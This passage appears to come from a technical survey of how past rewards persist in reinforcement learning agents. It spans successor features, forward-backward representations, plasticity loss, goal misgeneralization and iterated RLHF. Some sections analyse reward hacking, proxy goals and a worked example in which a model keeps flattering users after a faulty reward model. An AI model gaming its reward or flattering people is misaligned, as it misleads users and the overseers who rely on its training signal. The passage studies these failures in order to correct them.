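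A new reward may not be a weighted sum of the old features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) adds a term to the bound for the largest gap between the new reward and the closest one that the features can express. It also shows that the reward functions of earlier tasks can serve as the features. If a company's new grader were 0.7 times one old grader plus 0.3 times another, for example, the successor features would be ordinary action values under each old grader. In a first-person 3D environment, the paper's agent had good policies for unfamiliar tasks almost immediately.

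### Two rooms with two exits

Successor features can fail even when the agent knows the new reward exactly. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then between two exits. The exits give rewards of 5 and 0 in room 1, and 3 and 0 in room 2. The agent learns to enter room 1, and its policy in either room is to take the first exit. The features record which exit it used, and there is no discounting.

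Now room 1's exits change to 0 and 10, while room 2 stays the same. The agent receives the new weights and re-values its first choice:

| First choice | Exit predicted under the old policy | Old value | New value | Best available now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | First | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Room 2 | First | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent enters room 2 and gets 3 instead of 10. If it started in room 1, it would take the second exit, because there its prediction for each exit is just that exit. Its mistake is at the first choice, where it predicts that in room 1 it will act as it would have under the old reward. This is a form of carryover in the agent's predictions rather than its preferences.

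The theorem still holds, because the old policy would now earn 0 and the agent earns 3. One remedy is to keep learning. If the agent replays the stored step from the start into room 1, it can update that prediction to the exit it would now take. Another is to store a second policy that takes the second exit in both rooms. Room 1 would then have a value of 10, and the two policies together are enough for any payoffs on the four exits. Whether an agent adapts at once therefore depends on whether it once trained under a reward favouring the second exits.

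### The same mistake in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people store predictions of this kind. In one experiment, participants guided a figure through a castle, choosing one of two middle rooms and then a door to a treasure room. After they learned the layout, something changed, and they practised only from the later rooms before making a single choice from the first room.

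In one condition, the treasure changed but the old predictions of where each choice led still held. In another, the available doors changed. In the third, as in the two-room example, a large new treasure changed which door was best in a middle room. A learner that relied only on successor predictions would adapt only to the first change, while one that planned each step afresh would adapt equally well to all three.

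The 88 participants who had learned the task changed their first choice more often after the first kind of change than after either of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants still changed their choice more often after those two than when nothing in the castle had changed, so some people did adapt to them. Of the models the researchers fitted, only a mixture of successor predictions and planning matched this pattern.

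In another experiment, 58 people watched chains of three images that led to rewards. They revised their preferences more when the final rewards swapped than when the connections to them swapped. They also answered more slowly when the connections swapped, as one would expect if they were planning. A planner that learned rewards faster than connections could produce the same difference, and *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner. The castle experiment is evidence against this explanation, because the new treasure also changed the reward and people still adapted to it less well.

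### Forward-backward representations

In the two-room example, the agent predicted the behaviour of a policy shaped by the old reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) avoids this by letting the predicted policy depend on the new reward. Its agent turns each reward function into a list of d numbers, z, and has a policy for every z. The agent learns a forward function, F(s, a, z), which represents where the policy for z leads, and a backward function, B(s, a), which represents how to reach a given state and action. Training makes F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) match how often the policy for z will reach (s′, a′) from (s, a), relative to how common (s′, a′) is in the training data.

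When a reward arrives, the agent computes

z = the average of r(s, a)B(s, a) over the training data,

and in each state takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If training is perfect, this product is the action value of the policy for z under the reward r. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own action values, and any policy with that property is optimal. In the two-room example, the new reward selects a policy that takes the exit worth 10, so F predicts that exit and the agent enters room 1.

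The training data contain no rewards, but the agent trains on artificial ones. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free" because training requires sampling values of z. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), each z corresponds to a weighted sum of the features in B. Training on random values of z therefore trains the agent on random rewards of that form.

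Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With a large enough d, it reached arbitrary target positions about as reliably as agents trained specifically to reach targets. It also handled tasks those agents could not take on after training, such as going to the nearer of two targets or avoiding forbidden places, though the evidence for these is sample trajectories rather than scores. With d = 25, the agent in one maze often stopped right next to its goal, because a short list of numbers blurs the details of the reward.

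### Accepting a reward at test time

Later researchers call this problem zero-shot reinforcement learning. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the agent first trains on a fixed set of transitions without rewards, then receives a reward function and must produce a policy with no further learning or planning. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward methods did better than successor-feature methods across a wider range of settings.

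Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. With a smaller d, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, with three levers and d = 2, z has too few numbers to distinguish every set of three payoffs. Some reward that is higher for one lever than another therefore gives z = 0, which makes the agent indifferent between all the levers. Multiplying that reward by 1,000 still gives z = 0 but makes the error 1,000 times as large.

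Zheng and colleagues also found that training did not converge to an exact solution in a problem with only three states, even after 100,000 updates. Each change in the predictions changes the policy, which changes what the agent should predict. Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, always predicts the consequences of the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged in the three-state problem and scored 24 per cent higher on average in ten sets of simulated control tasks, though the results varied a lot:

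| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The first three rows are returns with a maximum of 1,000, and the last two are success rates in per cent. These agents can act sensibly on a reward they were not trained on, but they are far from optimal for every reward, and forward-backward agents nearly always fail on the cube task.

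One step of improvement is sometimes enough. If the data for the two-room example came from an agent that picked exits at random, the predicted values after the change would be 5 for room 1 and 1.5 for room 2. The agent would enter room 1 and then choose the exit worth 10. But if room 1's exits paid 0 and 5 and both of room 2's paid 3, the predictions would be 2.5 and 3, and the agent would enter room 2 and miss the exit worth 5.

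*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that learning from a fixed dataset can also produce errors for actions missing from the data. Some objectives, such as visiting two places equally often, cannot be written as a reward for each step. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that the standard method may fail to find the uniformly random policy even when that policy is optimal.

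### A model of consequences with the reward as an input

All these agents learn the consequences of their actions and take the reward as a separate input. The influence of old rewards therefore depends on how the agent estimates that input, as it did for the simple learning rules. A forward-backward agent's task vector z is linear in the reward, so if half the labels used to compute z predate a change, and old and new labels are spread evenly over states and actions, the agent follows the best policy it has for the average of the two rewards. If nobody recomputes z after the reward changes, the agent keeps pursuing the old reward.

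Changing the input redirects the agent only as far as its policies and features allow. The two-room agent lacked a suitable policy. Features can be the limit in the earlier example of the lamp that lights up over the better lever. If the agent's only feature is whether it pulled the lit lever, its weight on that feature is 0.8 in both regimes, so the swap doesn't change its behaviour and it follows a stable proxy.

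When the lamp moves to the worse lever, the agent's weight falls to 0.2 as the payoffs come in, but its predicted payoff for the dark lever is always 0 because that lever has no feature. The agent therefore keeps pulling the lit lever for 0.2 a round when it could get 0.8. It would switch only if the weight became negative, which can never happen with payoffs of 0 and 1.

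## What neural networks keep and lose when the reward changes

Most deep reinforcement learning agents, unlike those in the previous section, cannot take a new reward as an input. Their value estimates and policies are stored in neural network weights, so a change of reward affects them only through further updates. These updates change weights that many behaviours share, whereas an update in the two-lever task changes one estimate or one logit. This sharing causes problems that the averaging formulas leave out.

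### When the best agents never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. The definition starts from a basis, which is a set of policies, such as those given by all the settings of a network's weights. An agent learns by switching between these policies in response to experience. It has stopped learning if it behaves like one of them from some point on.

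In one example, the environment switches among ten MDPs that differ in rewards and transitions. At each step there is a 0.001 chance of a switch to another MDP, and the agent cannot see which one applies. Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning whose step size shrank to zero.

Whether a problem is continual depends on the basis. Suppose the two levers swap rates with probability 0.01 after every round, indefinitely. If the basis contains only "always left" and "always right", the best agents must keep switching between them. If it also contains the belief-updating policy, that policy is optimal and never needs replacing, so the problem is no longer continual. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that limits on memory and computation usually determine the basis in practice. For example, a network too small to infer the regime has to keep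 changing its weights.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on a new task reduces its error on the new data but does not protect the weights that earlier behaviour depends on. The resulting loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Wen and Itti (2018), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting problem by weight consolidation and long-term memory*, trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, then 4, 5 and 6, then 7, 8 and 9. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 99.24 per cent to 32.95 per cent.

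Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known remedy for forgetting, slows learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) used it to train networks on several Atari games in sequence without losing the earlier ones. It did less well in Wen and Itti's test, where accuracy on the first digits was only 41.02 per cent, and adding their own method raised this to 94.53 per cent. Replaying old experience also reduces forgetting, but the replayed experience includes the old rewards.

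The digit tasks are compatible, so one network could in principle do all three, but the rewards before and after a change often conflict. A policy without memory or a regime label can't pull left in regime A and right in regime B, so training should remove the preference for left after the swap. Forgetting is harmful if regime A returns, or if the updates also damage behaviour that the new reward still favours. If a developer has corrected a faulty grader, protecting the old weights would preserve the mistakes the correction was meant to remove. How much a network forgets should depend on how different the tasks are, but *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has yet quantified this relationship for reinforcement learning.

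### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn the newest task. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested Rainbow, a strong value-based algorithm for Atari games, on a repeating cycle of games. It played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next, and kept its weights and replay buffer throughout.

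Rainbow usually learned more slowly each time it returned to a game and ended with a worse policy, and eventually it stopped improving. Forgetting alone would not explain this, because an agent that only forgot each game would relearn it from scratch on every visit and reach the same score. This idealised agent's curve repeats Rainbow's first-visit results, and each curve averages only five runs because the experiments took weeks.

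Rainbow may have learned less on later visits to the game Alien because fewer of its units were active each time. Its units output zero when their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero gets no update to its incoming weights. On later visits, the gradients and weight changes shrank even though the prediction error stayed large. Abbas and colleagues found that an activation function that keeps both the positive and negative parts of each input helped the network go on learning.

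The effect also occurs outside Atari. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, report that standard methods gradually lose plasticity in both image classification and reinforcement learning, until they learn no better than a shallow network. A common test is Slippery Ant, in which a simulated robot has to keep running while the friction of the ground changes. In the version used in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the friction changes every 2 million steps. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the performance of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, fell sharply on this task, while a version of PPO that keeps reinitialising little-used units did almost as well at the end as at the start.

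Researchers have not found a single cause for the loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) lists inactive units, growing weights, less expressive networks and changes in the curvature of the loss function, and reports that none of these explains the loss of plasticity in every setting.

A network can lose plasticity with gradients that are too large, as in PPO with continuous actions, or too small, as in Rainbow. In PPO, the policy draws each action a from a normal distribution with mean μ, which the network supplies, and standard deviation σ. The gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient's size is about 1/σ. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1 as the policy becomes more certain, gradients become about ten times larger, and the sharpest curvature of the loss about a hundred times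 larger. Step sizes that were safe can then make training unstable. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds of this form under some assumptions. Their experiments suggest that several existing remedies work by influencing σ.

### Primacy bias

Early experience can also impair later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one version, they collected 100 transitions, updated the networks 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

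In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. The researchers gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised agent, which soon approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough, but the first agent's networks could no longer learn from them.

Their remedy is to reinitialise the last layers of the network, or all of it, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. This raised SAC's typical score across a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. Emptying the buffer as well severely hurt performance.

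These experiments never changed the reward, so the stored reward labels were always correct. If the reward changed, the reset network would relearn the old reward from its old records unless someone relabelled them. Resets also cause a temporary drop in performance. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this drop by training a second network in the background, which takes over whenever the first is reset, though they tested this mainly on fixed tasks. They regard primacy bias as a form of plasticity loss, and the two overlap, since in both cases a fresh network would learn more from the same data.

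Early data can dominate even if the network is undamaged. After k episodes, a buffer that keeps everything gives the latest episode a weight of 1/k. If the network has already minimised its error on the older episodes, their gradient is zero, so the update is only 1/k of the new episode's gradient, plus any effect of changes in the learning targets. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, derive this result and count it as a cause of plasticity loss. The sample-average learner is slow to change levers for the same reason. The paper proposes sampling older data less often, which improved learning on benchmarks with fixed rewards. If the reward changed, this would also reduce the influence of outdated labels.

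### Partial resets, gradual change and stored policies

Recent work has looked for gentler ways to restore plasticity. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, move each unit's incoming weights W part of the way towards a fresh random value ξ:

W ← (1 − r)W + rξ.

The fraction r is larger for units that contribute less to learning. The researchers trained agents on Slippery Ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse when an agent's return fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. Only their method had no collapses in 15 runs. When they lowered the threshold to 4,000, it still had none, while plain training and every method that fully resets units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. At a threshold of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods also had no collapses.

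A unit that contributes little now may have been important under an earlier reward. Resetting such units probably helps the network learn the latest reward but makes it do worse if an earlier reward returns.

Plasticity loss also depends on how suddenly the task changes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) compared abrupt and gradual changes in supervised learning. In one test, a network had to memorise random labels for a set of images, and then new random labels for the same images. In the gradual version, each label first blended into a uniform distribution and then into the new label. Plasticity loss was much smaller when the change was gradual. Liu and Mou explain that a small change moves the minimum of the loss only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it, whereas an abrupt change can leave the weights in a poor local minimum.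 The variation budget in the regret bounds does not make this distinction between sudden and gradual change.

If tasks return, an agent can store policies instead of relying on a single network. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) train a policy on each task in a series of small grid-world tasks, then store about 256 competent variants of it that behave differently. For each new or returning task, the system briefly tests a varied selection from the archive and continues training from the most promising policy. It learned more tasks than methods that keep a single model and recovered faster on earlier tasks. The best policy for an old task was often not the best starting point for another task.

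### Changing rewards and changing surroundings

These experiments are often cited together as evidence about changing tasks, but they changed different things:

| Experiment | What changed during training |
|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues, ten MDPs | Rewards and transitions |
| Abbas and colleagues, different Atari games | Images, dynamics and scale of rewards |
| Abbas and colleagues, modes of one game | Mainly dynamics |
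| Slippery Ant | Friction only |
| Nikishin and colleagues | Nothing in the task itself |
| McCutcheon and colleagues, other benchmarks | Whole tasks |
| Liu and Mou | Images, labels or text, with no rewards |
| Lillo and Cheney | Layouts and goals |

None of these experiments changed the reward alone. The Forager grid world, where networks without memory also lost plasticity, comes closer because its mushrooms may change in value. Liu and Mou's random labels also resemble a change of reward, because the inputs stay the same while the right answers change.

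A network may cope better if only the reward changes, since what it has learned about images and dynamics remains useful. When Abbas and colleagues switched between modes of a single game, Rainbow lost plasticity in Breakout. In Freeway it recovered faster on later visits to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it continued to do well in all but one mode. Language models may also be less affected. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on one task after another lost plasticity in a way that was hard to see in the training loss, although the entropy of their outputs changed markedly.

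### Stable proxies

A network can learn each new reward well and still keep a stable proxy, a habit that earned reward under all of them. For example, if a lamp is always above the better lever, the network may learn to go to the lamp and keep doing so each time the reward changes.

The best-known evidence that networks learn proxies comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

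The score alone can fail to show that an agent ignores the coin, because the agent often runs into it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent.

PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and here the critic and the policy had learned different proxies from the same reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it every time it got there, 114 times in all.

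The reward function in this experiment never changed. But suppose the developer stops rewarding coins and starts rewarding gems, and puts the gem where the coin used to be. The old and new reward functions would give different rewards in any level that contains both objects in different places. In every training level, though, running right earns the full reward before and after the change. No other action has a positive advantage, so policy gradient would not push the policy away from running right, even after ten more changes of this kind.

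Training removes a proxy only if the training data include situations where following it earns less than some alternative, and the agent tries that alternative. A change of reward can create such situations, such as when the developer moves the gem to the left-hand end. More varied levels can also create them without a change of reward. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in about half of those levels, it loses only about 1 per cent of its total reward. This can be enough to change its behaviour because looking for the coin loses no reward in the other 98 per cent of levels, so no updates favour ignoring it.

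How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later found coins anywhere. But agents trained in a maze with the cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

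Some proxies are useful steps towards the reward. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. If a developer replaced the chests with locked doors, collecting keys would still help the agent earn the reward. Anything that helps to earn many different rewards is therefore likely to be a stable proxy.

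The agents that learned to look for the coin had seen randomly placed coins throughout training. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent that had already learned to run right would learn to look for the coin as easily if randomly placed coins appeared only late in training, when it might have lost plasticity. Resetting the network could help then, but if the coin were still always at the end of the training levels, the reset network could learn to run right again.

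## Carryover between rounds of reward-model retraining in RLHF

Chatbot developers routinely change the reward alone when they retrain the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which none of the experiments in the previous section did. A behavior learned in an early round can persist after the reward model that produced it is replaced. Whether it does depends largely on which earlier policy each new round starts from and uses as a reference.

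### Reward models and the KL penalty

RLHF usually starts with a language model that developers have fine-tuned on good example responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that it is often much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, which is why the next stage uses comparisons. The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

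1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

where r is the reward model's score. If 80 per cent of people prefer y, the two scores should differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing.

Developers then train the policy to earn high scores. The reward model can be wrong, and a policy that moves far from the fine-tuned model may exploit its errors, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀. For each prompt, the policy π should maximise

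Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence of π from π₀. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. If π₀ gives a certain response half the time and π always gives it, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is necessary because of overoptimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022 using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score. With more optimisation, the learned score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first, then levels off or falls.

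### Why developers retrain the reward model

The reward model learns from the fine-tuned model's responses, but training changes the responses it has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a result of this mismatch, and shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. The paper's method retrains the reward model without new comparisons, using importance weights that give more influence to old responses the current policy is likely to produce.

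Developers can also collect new comparisons of the updated policy's responses, which makes the rewards adaptive. The policy and the reward model can be updated at different rates. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses two policy updates for each reward model update.

### The latest reward or the sum of all rewards

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Let

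π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β[ln π*(y) − ln π₀(y) + ln Z]. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in ln π₀ cancel, which leaves

β ln Z − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*.

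Now suppose that developers repeat the process for k rounds, with reward models r₁ to rₖ. Gauthier and colleagues note that the penalty can refer either to a fixed base model or to the previous round's policy. With a fixed base model, the best policy in round k is

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(rₖ(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The earlier reward models have dropped out. If the penalty refers to the previous policy, each round multiplies the result of the last one:

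πₖ(y) ∝ πₖ₋₁(y) exp(rₖ(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) exp((r₁(y) + … + rₖ(y))/β).

The policy now depends on the sum of all the rewards, regardless of their order. Because the sum is k times the average, a single round with the average of the k reward models and a penalty k times weaker would produce the same policy. The update rule is the same as weighted majority, with rounds of retraining in place of rounds of play.

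We can extend the two-lever task to ten rounds of retraining. Suppose the base model gives two responses, left and right, equally often, and β is 0.5. The reward model scores left 0.6 higher in the first six rounds and right 0.6 higher in the last four. If every round uses the base model as the reference, the final policy gives the right response 77 per cent of the time. If each round uses the previous policy as the reference, the score differences add up to 1.2 in favour of left, and the final policy gives the left response 92 per cent of the time.

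A correction can therefore take several rounds to work. Suppose a flattering reply deserves a score 0.5 below a plain one, but the first reward model wrongly scores it 1 higher. Every later reward model is right. With β = 0.5 and a base model that gives both replies equally often, the probability of flattery is:

| Round | Score of flattery relative to plain | Fixed reference | Previous policy as reference |
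|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

If the later reward models had instead scored the two replies equally, the policy that uses its predecessor as its reference would have kept flattering 88 per cent of the time in every later round. In that setting, a habit persists even after its reward is removed, until a later reward model scores it below the alternative.

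These formulas assume that every round reaches its optimum and that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. Neither assumption holds exactly for a neural network. The optimum depends on the reference policy but not on the policy that training starts from, while the result of a shorter run depends on both.

### Shared flaws and one-off errors

We can split the reward model's score for a response in round i into a part s that every round shares and an error eᵢ specific to that round. The shared part includes real quality, but also any flaw that recurs in every round, such as a preference for long answers. Suppose the errors are independent across rounds, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ.

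After k rounds that each use the previous policy as the reference, the shared part of the error contributes k·s to the total score. Independent errors partly cancel, so they contribute only about √k·σ. Suppose every reward model overrates long answers by 0.2, and the one-off error in comparing a long answer with a short one is typically 0.5. The table shows how much each kind of error adds to the total score behind the policy, before we divide by β.

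| Setup | After 1 round (shared / one-off) | After 4 rounds | After 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reward model, fixed reference | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Mean of all reward models, fixed reference | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Latest reward model, previous policy as reference | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 5 / 2.5 |

With β = 0.5 and a fixed reference policy, the shared flaw multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one by about 1.5, no matter how many rounds there are. If each round instead uses the previous policy as its reference, the factor is about 22,000 after 25 rounds. Real quality grows in the same way, so the policy also gets much better at whatever the reward models consistently get right. Averaging reward models reduces the one-off errors but not the shared flaw, which is a stable proxy.

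In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because retraining is supposed to find the responses that the last reward model overrated and lower their scores. This helps a policy with a fixed reference immediately, but it only gradually offsets an error already in the sum, as the flattery example shows.

Errors can also reinforce themselves. Gauthier and colleagues calculate how the policy's responses change the next reward model. Standard training leaves this influence out of the gradient of the policy's objective, although including it would make the policy put less weight on responses that the current reward model overrates. The policy therefore exploits the reward model's blind spots, and feedback on its responses can reinforce the errors. In the small-scale tests, this was especially likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true objective. A blind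 spot that survives every retraining belongs to the shared part of the reward. Adding the missing term back as a penalty prevented collapse in simulations and in a pipeline using Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, so the researchers could measure the true score throughout. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained on had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

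| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Newest only, a sample from every round, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, mean score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Similar with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Fine-tuned model, previous policy, or a blend | Restarting from the fine-tuned model was most robust |

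Retraining helped with every method. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the fine-tuned model. With the policy restarted each round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at that distance. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after four.

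Continuing from the previous policy worked worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A policy trained on the same kind of data but restarted each round improved in every round. The blended start improved steadily on average, but it could not correct runs that had overoptimized badly.

This ranking fits the derivation. A restarted policy with a fixed reference depends only on the latest reward model, while a continued one also carries the earlier rewards. The blend should come in between. In the blended runs, the penalty refers to the starting policy of the round. If we blend log-probabilities, giving weight η to the previous policy and 1 − η to the policy that it started from, the exponent in round k becomes

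[η(r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁) + rₖ]/β.

All past rewards count, but at reduced weight. With η = 0.5, the flattery example would reach an even split in round 2 rather than round 3. This calculation only approximates the method of Wolf and colleagues, who interpolate between whole models.

The experiment does not test the formulas closely, however, because its runs stop before the optimum. With β = 0.0001, the penalty for a divergence of 200 nats is only 0.02 in reward. At the optimum, a difference of 0.01 between two scores would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by e¹⁰⁰. The starting policy and the number of PPO steps limited the drift much more than the penalty did.

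Carryover should still occur in such runs, because plain policy gradient on two options also follows the running sum of rewards. But Wolf and colleagues offer another explanation for the continued policy's failure, which is that long training had reduced the entropy of its outputs. When a policy rarely produces alternatives, training provides little evidence that they are better. To separate the two explanations, one could score a fixed set of responses with every round's reward model and check whether the final policy's preferences follow the latest scores or the sum across rounds.

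Repeated retraining may also never converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's responses gives the same reward model. A theorem guarantees convergence to a stable model if, among other things, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO does not generally meet this condition because, in the exact solution, a small β turns a tiny change in scores into a large change in behaviour.

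Old preferences still affect a restarted policy if the developer keeps the old comparisons in the reward model's training data. This was harmless in Wolf and colleagues' experiment because the gold model never changed, so the old comparisons were still correct. But suppose a company changes its guidelines partway through. In the first 600 comparisons, 80 per cent of judges prefer short answers, and in the next 400, 80 per cent prefer long ones. Overall, 56 per cent prefer short answers, so a reward model trained on all the comparisons scores short answers about 0.24 higher. A policy restarted from the base model would still learn to give short answers, like the sample-average learner that keeps pulling left.

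### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

Restarting also requires a reward model that can guide a policy from the beginning of training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether learned rewards can do this. They trained an agent, the sampler, alongside a reward model that learned from comparisons of the sampler's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new, randomly initialised agent, the relearner.

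One experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the sampler earned a higher true reward, but the relearners earned a lower one. This is probably because a well-trained sampler mostly produces good runs, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons involving poor or middling behaviour. It then gives little useful guidance to a relearner, which starts out behaving poorly.

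In another experiment, an agent earned a reward for staying in one of two rooms. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. The samplers had rarely visited the other room, where the reward networks sometimes gave spuriously high scores. Averaging five networks reduced these scores, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. Longer sampler training did not significantly increase failures in these smaller environments, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalize.

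These failures show that a policy's good behaviour can depend on the whole series of reward models it trained on. Training on the last one alone may not reproduce that behaviour, in which case carryover is useful. Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies did not have this problem, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest comparisons, but they started from a fine-tuned language model whose responses were already sensible.

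### Repairing the reward during training

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person has written, such as average traffic speed. An agent can exploit this one by having cars block the on-ramps to a motorway. In each round, people compare the behaviour of the current policy with that of a safe reference policy. The method then fits a correction g to all the comparisons so far, and the next reward is

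r_written + g.

Each round's correction replaces the previous one, so the corrections do not add up. In the paper's algorithm, each round's policy is the optimal one for the corrected reward, so nothing carries over through the policy either. Only the comparisons from earlier rounds affect later ones.

Comparisons alone often do not determine the correction to the written reward. If people prefer one run but the written reward ranks another higher, the correction could raise the preferred run's score or lower the other's. The method favours lowering the other's, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that overrate bad behaviour. It also keeps the correction near zero where the written reward already agrees with people. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives with substantially fewer comparisons.

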